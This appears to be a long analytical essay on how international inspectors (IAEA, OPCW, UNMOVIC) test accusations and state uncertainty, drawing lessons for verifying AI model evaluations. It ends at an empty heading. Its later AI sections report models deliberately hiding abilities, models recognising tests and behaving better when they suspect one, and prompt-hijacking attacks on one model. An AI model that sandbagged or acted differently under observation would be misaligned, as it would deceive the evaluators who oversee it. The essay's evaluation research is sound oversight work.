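The 440.9-kilogram figure in nearly every news story about Iran's stockpile gives its size as of 13 June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains how the agency reached that figure and says the agency can no longer give the stockpile's size, composition or location.

The unverified 8 kilograms hardly matter. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium as an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly what someone might need to make a bomb. At 60% enrichment, about 42 kilograms of uranium contain that much uranium-235. Iran therefore had between ten and eleven significant quantities, and the unverified 8 kilograms came to a fifth of one. The agency aims to detect the loss of a single significant quantity within a month, so by the end of July 2025 it was already reminding Iran that a check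 was overdue, according to IAEA (2026). By November 2026 the delay had reached 17 months, which anyone can compare with the one-month goal because the IAEA publishes its goals.

Attempts to restore inspectors' access have repeatedly failed. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025. It agreed on new inspection procedures with Grossi in Cairo that September but cancelled them on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped inspecting. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, and Grossi expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But by September Iran had allowed no inspections since the Board's June meeting. On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China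 and Niger voting against, as Gauquelin and Zappei (2026) report in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November Grossi told the Board his inspectors had visited only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr in the past quarter. The agency also doesn't know exactly where at Isfahan one of Iran's enrichment plants is. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency can't say whether the plant contains any nuclear material.

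Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, denied that Iran had been in non-compliance and blamed the bombing for the situation the Board was complaining about, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) reports that Iran also calls normal inspections "materially impracticable" while the threat continues. The bombing can't account for the original finding, which the Board made the day before the bombing started. Damage also doesn't explain the lack of access at every site. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the 2025 strikes did not touch. In the months before its June 2026 report, inspectors had no access to ten of them, all but the three units at Bushehr, although the second war may have made some of the ten dangerous to visit.

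Iran's fear that disclosing the stockpile's locations would help its enemies target it is much harder to dismiss. In November 2025 the Board asked for regular reports on the stockpile that would include its "locations". The agency's reports are supposed to be confidential, but Reuters quoted the latest one on the day it came out. An Iranian official could reasonably conclude that any location given to the inspectors would soon be in the newspapers. The Board could address this worry by asking inspectors to report only the total amount of uranium and the date they measured it, while a few named officials held the record of its locations. Iran might still refuse, but it would lose its best argument for refusing.

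### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

In an earlier dispute, the IAEA could use its own samples to show that a declaration was wrong. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon plant, and laboratories found signs that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

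The dates come from radioactive decay. Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which sets the clock back to zero. If *R* is the amount of americium-241 divided by the remaining plutonium-241, the time since separation in years is

t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R).

The formula ignores the americium's own decay, which is very slow. The ratio is about 0.05 one year after separation, about 0.10 after two years, and about 0.16 after three. Laboratories can easily distinguish these values.

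Poor chemistry could explain a sample that seems too old, because americium left behind in the separation makes the plutonium look older than it is. It can't make the plutonium look younger, so the 1991 date was the hardest for North Korea to explain. But purifying the 1990 batch again would also have removed americium and made the plutonium look newly separated. The dates alone showed that workers had done more chemistry than North Korea had declared, not that they had made more plutonium. The evidence for more plutonium came from the waste, where the mixture of plutonium isotopes did not match the product North Korea had handed over. This suggested that some of the waste came from other fuel. Estimates that North Korea had enough plutonium for one or two bombs also depended on guesses about how much fuel it had removed from its reactor.

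Waste from the plant would have helped to settle the quantity, and American satellites had photographed two places where North Korea seemed to be hiding some of it. In February 1993 the IAEA's staff showed the images to the Board in a closed session. They appeared to show one waste store buried and planted over, and the lower floor of another building covered with earth. On 25 February the Board, without a vote, called on North Korea to admit inspectors to both sites.

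North Korea answered that the sites were military and that the IAEA was acting on intelligence from a country still technically at war with North Korea. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to report North Korea to the Security Council. North Korea later suspended its withdrawal but never allowed the inspection.

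Showing the images therefore did not persuade North Korea, but it probably helped persuade the Board. Even China, which voted against the April resolution, let the February one pass. The Board could not verify photographs from an interested government, but it needed them only to justify a request for access. The case that the declaration was false rested on samples that inspectors had taken from North Korea's own plant. But American laboratories did some of the analysis, so the IAEA would have had a stronger case if it had sent portions to a laboratory in a country that North Korea trusted more.

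### Opening an AI test without publishing it

AI evaluators seldom need evidence from intelligence sources, except for allegations like those in the American distillation advisory. They mainly need to keep their tests confidential, because publishing a task that requires a model to exploit an unpatched software flaw is dangerous, and any task loses its value once developers can train on it. Evaluators can still let outsiders check a great deal of their work if they plan what to disclose before they start.

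Evaluators should publish their method before they run a test, including how they will score answers, how many attempts the model gets and what score they will treat as alarming. Critics can then object before anyone knows the result, and the evaluators can't move the threshold afterwards.

The tasks can stay secret at this stage, but the evaluators should commit to them by publishing hashes. They should add a different long random number to each task and publish a separate hash for each, because with one hash of the whole set they could later prove what was in it only by revealing all of it. With separate hashes, they can show task 17 and its random number to a reviewer, who checks them against the seventeenth hash and learns nothing about the other tasks. The evaluators should publish the hashes before they send the model any questions. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the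 developer can read every task as it arrives, and might otherwise claim that the evaluators replaced some of them later.

Different readers then get different amounts of detail:

| Who | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | The method, the hashes, scores by type of task, and some harmless examples |
| The developer and its government | The same, plus the exact settings and a description of each failure |
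| Agreed reviewers | A random sample of tasks with the full logs, read in a secure room |
| A few cleared specialists | Everything |

Harmless sample tasks help lay readers see what a test is like. For example, evaluators can publish a task in which the model breaks into a program written for practice. Such samples tend to be easier than the rest of the test, so evaluators should also publish the model's score on them. If the model solved nine of the ten published tasks but only a third of the full set, readers will know not to judge the test's difficulty by the samples.

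### One disclosure, step by step

Suppose a government institute writes 200 hacking tasks. On 1 March it publishes its method and a hash of each task, and says it will treat a score above 20% as alarming. On 10 March a company in a rival country releases a new open-weight model. The institute tests the model and reports on 20 April that the model solved 62 of the 200 tasks, or 31%. The rival government calls the report a fabrication.

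The institute invites six reviewers, two nominated by each government and two from other countries, to read 40 of the tasks. Neither side should control which 40, so each picks a random number, publishes its hash, and reveals the number only after the other has published its hash. A simple program uses the sum of the two numbers to pick the tasks. As long as one side chose its number at random and kept it secret, the other can't steer the draw.

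The reviewers check each task against its hash, read the logs and rerun the tasks on a copy of the model whose hash matches the public release. They are looking mainly for faulty tasks, such as one that marks a wrong answer as a success. If 13 of the 200 tasks were faulty, a random sample of 40 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If the reviewers found none but there were 13 after all, and the model had scored on every one, removing them would leave 49 successes in 187 tasks, or 26%, which is still above the threshold.

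The rival government's possible accusations fare differently:

| Accusation | How far the disclosure answers it |
|---|---|
| "They wrote the tasks to catch our model" | Largely: the hashes are older than the model's release |
| "The tasks are rigged" | Largely: its own nominees read a random sample |
| "The logs are fake" | Largely: the reviewers ran the same tasks again |
| "They ran ten tests and published the worst" | Not by hashes alone |
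| "They only test foreign models" | Not at all |
| "Solving puzzles doesn't make a model dangerous" | Not at all, though critics can argue from the published method |

An institute could commit to ten sets of tasks and open only the one that gave the result it wanted. To rule this out, it would have to number every set in a public register and report a score for each one it used. It could answer the complaint about foreign models by running the same 200 tasks on its own country's models and publishing those scores too. Disclosure cannot settle the last accusation, because it is about what the test means.

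Review also carries a risk. The rival government's nominees may describe the 40 tasks to the company, whose next model would then do suspiciously well or refuse suspiciously often on them. The institute should retire those tasks, which leaves it with 160 that the reviewers haven't seen. Tasks about pathogens call for more caution, because a reviewer who learns a dangerous method from them can't unlearn it. A smaller panel of specialists who already know the field would be safer for these tasks, though fewer people would trust its judgment.

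The rival government may also refuse to nominate anyone, perhaps because it expects the reviewers to agree with the institute. The institute can then go ahead with the reviewers from other countries and publish its letter of invitation, so that readers know the government was invited and declined.

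## Testing rival explanations and stating certainty

Reviewers who have read every log can still disagree about what a result means. Before reporting a conclusion, investigators need to check whether another explanation fits the evidence equally well, and then word the conclusion no more strongly than the evidence allows. The accused government often offers its own explanation, which helps because investigators can test it.

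### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before someone states a conclusion. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022), a study of the International Court of Justice, describes two that courts use. Under "preponderance of evidence", often called the balance of probabilities, a party wins if its evidence outweighs the other side's. Proof "beyond reasonable doubt" requires near-certainty. International courts apply such standards less formally than national courts.

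International fact-finders usually apply the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". In the IIT's report on Douma, the OPCW (2023) explains this standard as having "a sufficient and reliable body of information", but gives no percentage. A reader can't tell from the phrase alone whether the investigators are 60% or 99% sure.

The right probability threshold for acting on an accusation depends on the consequences. Officials who act whenever the probability exceeds *t* are in effect treating action on a false accusation as t/(1 − t) times as bad as inaction on a true one. At a threshold of 50% the two mistakes count equally, and at 90% acting on a false accusation counts nine times as much. A court that can imprison someone should therefore require a higher probability than an inspector whose report leads to a diplomatic vote.

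The IIT can't assign criminal responsibility to individuals or make a final ruling that a state broke the Convention, because it is not a court. Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, argues that Syrian prosecutors should not charge any detainee with chemical weapons crimes unless they can identify a specific incident and evidence. The Douma report identifies an incident, but the IIT could not establish who gave the orders, so a prosecutor would need more evidence to convict a particular officer.

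### Three ways to report finding nothing

Investigators who find nothing can write that they found no evidence, that they found evidence of absence, or that they cannot give assurance. Readers often treat these as the same, but the difference depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Take someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a country has a hidden stockpile, and then learns that inspectors looked and found nothing:

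| Chance that the search would have found a real stockpile | Her estimate that one exists, after a search that found nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

"We found no evidence" is true in every row, but only a search like those in the last two rows gives good evidence of absence. "We cannot give assurance" is the honest wording when inspectors can't estimate the first column, usually because somebody has kept them out, as Iran has done since 2025. Governments exploit the ambiguity when the accused treats "no evidence" as an acquittal or the accuser treats "no assurance" as a sign of guilt.

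### What the IIT tested at Douma

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission concluded that someone had used a toxic chemical at Douma in April 2018, but two OPCW inspectors disputed this. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team then spent two years investigating who was responsible. It assessed 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples, and hired ten outside specialists. In January 2023 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders, and that chlorine from the one that landed on a roof terrace had killed 43 people.

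Syria and Russia said that armed groups and the White Helmets, a rescue organisation, had staged the attack with Western support. "Staged" can mean several things, so the IIT broke the claim into versions it could test separately. Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. A yellow cylinder on a roof doesn't help, because it would be there whether a helicopter crew dropped it or someone placed it to stage an attack.

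| Version | What it predicts | What the IIT found |
|---|---|---|
| Someone doused the sites with bleach | Compounds that bleach can form, wherever someone poured it | A compound that bleach is not known to form, and lower levels on the street than near the terrace cylinder |
| Old pesticide left the compounds | Pentachlorophenol, the pesticide's main ingredient | None |
| Stagers brought in people killed elsewhere | Wounds, or deaths at the wrong time | No visible wounds, and rigor mortis that fits deaths that evening |
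| Stagers carried the cylinders into place | Little impact damage, and holes with another cause | Marks from the roof's metal mesh on one cylinder, and no sign of an explosion at the hole |
| Stagers dropped them from a building next door | A much taller neighbour | None beside the terrace, and one about 15 metres taller beside the bedroom |
| Someone fired them from the ground | A rocket motor or a suitable launcher | Neither |

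Some of these versions are easy to rule out. An object that falls 15 metres reaches about 17 metres per second, but the IIT's experts estimated that the bedroom cylinder hit the roof at 50 to 60 metres per second. Other versions need a closer look.

### Bleach or chlorine gas

When chlorine or bleach meets phenols, a common family of organic chemicals, chlorine atoms attach to the phenol one at a time, and each makes the next harder to add. Concentrated chlorine gas can add four. Bleach can add three, but no published study has shown it adding a fourth. So tetrachlorophenol, the compound with four, distinguishes the two explanations.

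The IIT reports this compound in only one sample from the building with the terrace, a piece of concrete that an unnamed third party collected on 8 April 2018. An OPCW-designated laboratory received it on 24 July. The IIT says it traced who held the concrete between those dates, but Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin, reasonably asked who the third party was. The FFM's own concrete sample from the edge of the hole contained only the compound with three chlorine atoms, which bleach can also produce.

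The case against bleach does not depend only on the third party's sample. At the other site, the FFM itself had collected a pillow cover and paint chips that contained tetrachlorophenol. It had also taken a copper wire from the terrace building, but nobody analysed the wire until the IIT sent it to a forensic laboratory. The green coating on the wire matched exposure to chlorine gas, not ordinary corrosion. Wood from both buildings contained bornyl chloride together with trichlorophenol. To fake that combination, someone would have had to treat the wood with acid and bleach, rinsing it in between, and even specialists did not commonly know that inspectors might look for it.

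The IIT also addressed Whelan's complaint that trichlorophenol might be part of the normal environment. A control sample taken 20 metres outside the terrace building contained no reportable chlorinated phenols. This is the right kind of comparison, but it is only one sample, and samples from inside similar buildings that had not been attacked would have been better.

The chemical evidence shows that chlorine gas was present, which Russia had not disputed. It doesn't show that the gas arrived by air, because someone staging the attack could have carried up a real chlorine cylinder and broken its valve. The chemistry therefore rules out the cruder versions of the staging claim, and the other versions must be tested against the physical damage.

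### Dropped or placed

The IIT reviewed the engineering assessment by Henderson, one of the two dissenters. He had assumed that any helicopter would have flown at 500 metres or higher. He calculated that a cylinder dropped from that height would have gone right through the terrace. It had not, so he inferred that nobody had dropped it. The IIT's experts pointed out that his result counts against a drop from 500 metres or more, but not against a lower one.

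He had also found no way for the second cylinder to fit through the bedroom roof with its valve intact. The IIT estimated the cylinder and its metal frame at 167.5 centimetres long and the hole at 166. But the impact had bent the frame's fins and torn its tail, which would have shortened them to about 150 centimetres. This is a good answer, and anyone with the photographs and measurements can check it.

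The IIT's expert ran almost 80,000 computer simulations and found that a drop from about 175 metres could explain both landings. A cylinder that left the helicopter tilted at 101 degrees landed flat, as in the bedroom, and one tilted at 105 degrees landed nose first, as on the terrace. A model this sensitive can reproduce many different landings once someone adjusts the starting angle, so even this many simulations show that a drop was possible without making it much more likely. The mesh marks and the sheared valve are more persuasive, because there is no obvious reason why a cylinder that someone had carried upstairs and set down would have them.

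Air resistance alone also doesn't fully answer Russia's argument about altitude. The IIT's expert put the cylinder with its frame at about 297 kilograms. By the usual drag formula, something that heavy could reach roughly 100 metres per second even if it fell flat, but the damage implied only 50 to 60. The helicopter must therefore have flown low, and the IIT concluded that it was below 1,000 metres. Russia had cited 2,000 metres, and the IIT's own first report had suggested that about 4,000 metres would reduce the danger by day. The IIT replied that this attack took place after sunset and that the helicopters could easily fly below 1,000 metres. It inferred the height from the damage because neither Syria nor Russia supplied flight data.

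### Where the test was incomplete

The IIT's evidence on the bodies leaves some rival explanations open. Rigor mortis showed that the victims had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours before rescuers carried them out, but the same would be true of people who had suffocated elsewhere in Douma that evening. The absence of wounds counts against deaths from shrapnel, but not from smoke or dust.

The IIT has a better answer to the German toxicologists' doubts about why so few victims escaped. It asked a toxicologist who was new to the case to review anonymous accounts from 55 people, and obtained two separate models of how the gas spread. In the models, the stairs became impassable from the third floor after about 20 seconds and from the second after a minute. People sheltering in the basement had learned to climb to higher floors in a chemical attack, so some of them probably walked up into the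 densest gas. However, the IIT writes that the models allowed for different amounts of chlorine and rates of release, which is hard to reconcile with its statement in the next paragraph that every simulation used the same amount and rate. It also lists pinpoint pupils among the victims' symptoms but does not explain them in its discussion of symptoms. They are more typical of nerve agents, which no laboratory found.

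Someone also disturbed the terrace between 8 April and the FFM's visit on 21 April, rotating the cylinder and removing most of its frame. The IIT called this "immaterial", but listing which conclusions depended on where each object lay would have been more convincing. Nobody can now re-examine the cylinders. Syria, which had taken them for its own investigation, told the OPCW in July 2021 that an airstrike had destroyed them.

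The inference from "a helicopter" to "a Syrian helicopter" is the least direct. Russia flew the same type over the area. The IIT relied on a record of similar Syrian attacks and on flights from an airbase where it believed a Syrian unit kept seven of these helicopters. It also wrote that it had no conclusive information that anyone else operated the helicopters over Douma, but that lack of evidence does not rule out another operator.

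Elsewhere the IIT was admirably restrained. It would not say whether there had been one helicopter or two. It set aside a radio call sign that several sources had linked to the attack, because the times did not match. At least two sources said Syrian officers had discussed using chlorine that same evening. This would have been the most quotable evidence in the report, but the IIT could not corroborate it to its own standard, so it did not rely on it.

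### The replies, and what could still overturn the finding

Syria dismissed the finding within a week, according to ICTJ's *Syria Slams Chemical Watchdog Report on 2018 Attack* (2023). The Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) called the IIT illegitimate and its conclusions doubtful. Shulgin complained that an OPCW briefing had left Russia's questions unanswered. Yet Russia objected when France asked the Security Council to hear the IIT's coordinator (UN Security Council, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2023). That objection makes the complaint hard to take seriously, because the coordinator could have answered Russia's questions.

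Robinson makes a more substantial criticism in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*. He argues that the IIT incorporated the anomalies the dissenters identified into its account without resolving them, and that its conclusion is therefore untenable. He is right that some anomalies remain unresolved, such as the pinpoint pupils. But a finding can still hold if the rival explanations have worse problems. To stage the attack, people would have had to carry two assemblies of nearly 300 kilograms each up several flights of stairs, in separate buildings and under heavy bombardment, without anyone photographing them or coming forward. The IIT asked Syria and Russia for concrete evidence of staging. Syria did not reply, and Russia answered that the IIT had no legal basis.

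After Assad fell, two doctors and a nurse who had treated the wounded said that his government had coerced them into giving investigators false testimony, according to Al-Monitor (2024). Syria's new rulers would welcome this account, but the IIT had reported threats against medical staff nearly two years earlier. The Russian Mission to the UN maintains that the OPCW forged its Douma report and that a change of government in Damascus doesn't alter this.

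Jeles (2026) reports in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*, published by the state news agency, that by October 2026 the new government had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old chemical programme. These may make a much better test of the finding possible. If they include authentic flight records or orders for 7 April 2018, they could confirm the finding, identify a commander, or show that the helicopters over Douma were doing something else. The OPCW would help its credibility by announcing in advance which records it is looking for and which would lead it to withdraw the finding.

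### Iraq: the inspectors' wording

Investigators later searched Iraq thoroughly enough to show whose wording had been right. UN inspectors returned on 27 November 2002, under a Security Council resolution that gave the country a "final opportunity" to disarm. The IAEA looked for a nuclear programme. UNMOVIC, a separate UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

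The IAEA set out to verify the "existence or absence" of a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, so it was prepared to report either (IAEA, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*). It stated its findings more firmly as it saw more. By 27 January 2003 it had carried out 139 inspections at about 106 locations, and it reported that it had identified no prohibited nuclear activity "thus far" in the new or altered buildings it had inspected (Scoop, *Security Council Briefed By Chief UN Weapons Experts*). In February it was still investigating Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes (UN News, *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*). On 7 March, after three months, IAEA chief ElBaradei told the Security Council that the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived programme but had not finished examining Iraq's purchases of magnets, according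 to the United Nations.

The dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes shows how to test two explanations against each other. Most US intelligence agencies thought the tubes were for uranium centrifuges, though the State Department dissented, and Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. If Iraq was telling the truth, inspectors should have found a rocket that used tubes of the same size, with a matching history of purchases and design changes, and they did. The tubes also had much thicker walls than a centrifuge needs, so to use them in centrifuges Iraq would have had to redesign either the tubes or the machine. American officials pointed to the very precise dimensions Iraq had specified, but a cautious rocket engineer might ask for those too.

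ElBaradei worded his conclusion about the forged Niger papers narrowly, saying that "these specific allegations are unfounded", as quoted in Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*. He did not say that Iraq had never wanted uranium, so his statement would still have been correct if evidence of another attempted purchase had emerged.

Blix had a harder job, because Iraq had once had large chemical and biological stocks and could not document what had happened to all of them. By the end of February, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, 44 of them new, according to Scoop. It had found no significant stocks. In February, Blix told the Council that Iraqi papers left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. He warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but he did not rule out that they did.

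### How officials disputed them, and what turned up

American officials mostly repeated their claims. Secretary of State Colin Powell again told the Council that the tubes were for enrichment, just after ElBaradei had rejected that claim, according to Democracy Now! (2003). One US official admitted of the Niger forgeries, "We fell for it." On 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was "frankly" wrong and that the IAEA had repeatedly underestimated Iraq.

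Cheney had a point, since the agency had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war. That is a good reason to think a search less likely to succeed, and so to move up a row or two in the table of negative results. But the possibility that a search missed something is not evidence that there was anything to find. By then the IAEA had examined the two best-known pieces of nuclear evidence, the tubes and the Niger papers, and neither had held up.

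The United States invaded on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than 1,000 people, then searched the country with a freedom no UN inspector had enjoyed. It published its main report in the autumn of 2004:

| Question | Inspectors, early 2003 | US officials | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | No sign that they were for centrifuges | For centrifuges | Best explained by rockets |
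| Uranium from abroad | No sign of attempts since 1990 | Iraq had sought it in Africa | No evidence of attempts after 1991 |
| Nuclear programme | No evidence of a revival | Iraq was rebuilding it | No concerted effort to restart it after 1991 |
| Chemical and biological stocks | Unaccounted for, and possibly non-existent | Iraq had them | Only a few old munitions; Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 |

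The group's report is strong evidence because its government badly wanted a different answer. The report wasn't wholly reassuring about Iraq, since it concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. The inspectors had made no claim about his intentions, so this did not contradict them either, and they had nothing substantial to retract.

The inspectors' caution could not stop the war, partly because the resolution required Iraq to account for its weapons. The American government could treat every gap in the paperwork as a breach, whether or not any weapons existed, and could easily quote Blix's honest "not excluded" in support. The inspectors also wanted several more months, and the American government had not agreed to abide by their findings.

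Blix could perhaps have made the uncertainty harder to misuse. "Iraq has not documented the destruction of 1,000 tonnes" and "Iraq may still have 1,000 tonnes" are different statements, and he could have estimated how likely his inspectors were to have found a stock that size by then. A rough figure would have helped undecided Council members more than another list of unresolved questions.

### Why a clean AI test proves little

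An AI model that shows no dangerous behaviour in 300 tests may still misbehave occasionally. If it misbehaves with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − p)^300. At p = 1% this is about 5%, so a perfect record is just barely compatible with a true rate of 1%.

In general, the highest rate still compatible with *n* clean trials, at the usual 95% level, is

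p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For a model that people use a million times a day, the remaining uncertainty can be alarming:

| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, the test would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound.

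Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If evaluators run 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model does much the same thing in each run of a scenario, they learn about as much as they would from 30 trials, and the bound is closer to 9.5% than to 1%. If a grader misses 30% of failures, the bound from 300 independent trials rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

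### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Running more trials doesn't correct for under-elicitation, which occurs when a test understates what a model can do because the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Faults in the test environment, such as those the international network reported in 2026, have the same effect. A statement that a model "cannot" do something is therefore about the model, the tools and the testers together.

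A model might also underperform on purpose. In late 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of an exercise in which one team trained models to hide their abilities and another tried to identify those models from their behaviour. The second team could not do so reliably. Further training often recovered the hidden abilities, but this requires access to the weights or the developer's help.

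Such exercises suggest a way to make negative results more informative. Evaluators could hide a model with a known concealed ability among the ones they test, much as the OPCW hides control samples. This would show how often a team finds such abilities, and so how much weight to give its failure to find one in a new model. A reader who began at a 50% chance of a hidden ability should lower that to about 9% if the team usually finds nine in ten, but only to 33% if it finds half.

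### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models increasingly recognise tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning showed that they suspected a test. That same year, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with such suspicions in one of its models, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

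Tests that a model recognizes as tests don't show how it acts when it thinks nobody is checking. If it recognizes 80% of 300 tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 60 count as evidence of that behavior. With a perfect record, the upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 1% to about 5%. If it recognizes all 300, a perfect record gives no bound. Evaluators often can't tell how many tests the model recognized, because its written reasoning may not mention its suspicions.

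A government could also cite test recognition to dispute an alarming result, arguing that the model knew the scenario was fictional and played along. Sometimes that will be right. Evaluators can check by making the scenario more realistic and seeing whether the behaviour persists. They can also read the transcripts for signs of suspicion, but finding none doesn't prove that the model believed the scenario was real.

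### Rewriting an overclaim

CAISI's July 2026 test of GLM-5.2, in which every hijacking attack failed, shows how a sound negative result can turn into a bad headline. It would be easy to summarise the result as "GLM-5.2 cannot be hijacked", which CAISI did not write and one clever attacker could disprove. A better summary, assuming for illustration that each attack had one attempt at each task, would be:

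> We tried 31 publicly known attacks on four tasks, and none of the 124 attempts hijacked the downloaded GLM-5.2 model. We are confident that these attacks work less than about 2.5% of the time in this set-up. We have low confidence about how the model would handle new attacks, and the result does not cover Z.ai's hosted service. Seven or more successes in a repeat of these 124 attempts would contradict our result.

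The 2.5% comes from the formula above. If the true rate were that high, seven or more successes would occur only about 4% of the time, so a critic who got that many would have a serious objection, but a single success would not be enough. Confidence about new attacks is low for a different reason. The sample contains only 31 attacks, which would give a bound of about 9% even if they had been picked at random. Real attackers keep trying until something works rather than picking at random, and Z.ai could have trained its model against every attack on a public list.

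## Independence from governments

Critics can challenge even a carefully worded finding by asking who employs the people who wrote it. CAISI belongs to the government whose companies compete with Z.ai, and Z.ai's defenders need only point that out. Calling an evaluator "independent" is too vague to answer them, because every inspectorate relies on governments for something. It is easier to check who can appoint and dismiss the evaluator's head, pay for its work, grant it access, supply it with staff and intelligence, stop an inquiry, and decide what the public sees. Outsiders can find many of the answers in statutes, budgets and contracts.

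Each kind of government control can cause a different error. A ministry that chooses which models to test can create a misleading overall picture without altering any result. A state that lends inspectors may learn secrets from them but have no influence on the chemical analysis. A critic who objects to an evaluator's ties should therefore be able to explain how those ties could have changed the finding.

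### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 1997, and member states re-elected him in 2000, a year before his term ended. In early 2002 the United States, which paid about 22% of the budget, demanded that he leave, accusing him of mismanagement and confrontational conduct. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was considering an invasion.

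The United States lost the first vote and won the second. Stanič (2004), in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*, gives the figures and the voting rules:

| Vote in 2002 | For | Against | Abstained | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council, March | 17 | 5 | 18 | 28 (two-thirds of all 41 members) |
| Conference, April | 48 | 7 | 43 | 37 (two-thirds of votes cast for or against) |

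Abstentions helped Bustani in the Council but not in the Conference. Fewer than half of the 98 states in the Conference vote supported his dismissal. Governments that wanted neither to defend him nor to annoy Washington could abstain, and 43 did.

Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, the court that later ruled for Whelan. In July 2003 the judges found that the Conference had acted at "the insistent request of the United States". They held that an organisation cannot dismiss its head at will, because that would expose its officials to political pressure. They set aside his dismissal and awarded him 50,000 euros in moral damages, plus his pay for the rest of the term. He did not get his job back; an Argentine diplomat, Rogelio Pfirter, was by then running the OPCW.

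No evidence has emerged that the OPCW changed a technical finding because of Bustani's dismissal as Director-General. But the dismissal showed his successors that they could be removed too, and it gave the OPCW's opponents a lasting grievance to use. In October 2020, Russia tried to have Bustani brief the Security Council on Douma, but too few members agreed to hear him.

The United States does not always succeed in replacing agency heads who contradict it. In 2005 it opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei as head of the IAEA, after he had contradicted it on Iraq, but gave up when it found too little support. An AI inspectorate could make such campaigns harder by giving its head one long, non-renewable term and allowing dismissal only for proven misconduct, by a vote of two-thirds of all members.

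### UNSCOM and American intelligence

In 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began to look for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and kept paying their salaries. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane with American pilots.

The commission needed this help because Iraq was hiding weapons work. Inspectors used leads from governments to establish that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents, and in August it admitted that it had loaded them into bombs and missile warheads.

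In early 1999 the Boston Globe and the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM for its own purposes. According to the Post, American technicians had, without telling UNSCOM, hidden equipment in the commission's remote camera system to intercept Iraqi military messages. Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, and the accusation was partly true.

Suppliers' records could confirm Iraq's purchases of growth medium whoever had provided the lead, so the espionage did not discredit that evidence. It mainly damaged access, because a government has a good reason to refuse inspectors whose equipment may help a foreign air force. UNSCOM withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and never returned. Inspections did not resume until November 2002, nearly four years later, and the world knew much less about Iraq's weapons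 as a result.

The Security Council designed UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, to avoid these problems. Its inspectors were UN employees paid out of Iraqi oil revenue. Hans Blix accepted intelligence from governments but insisted on giving them nothing in return. Outsiders cannot easily verify that information flows only one way, so an AI inspectorate could let the host company examine every device that evaluators bring in and keep a copy of every file they take out.

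### From the JIM to the IIT

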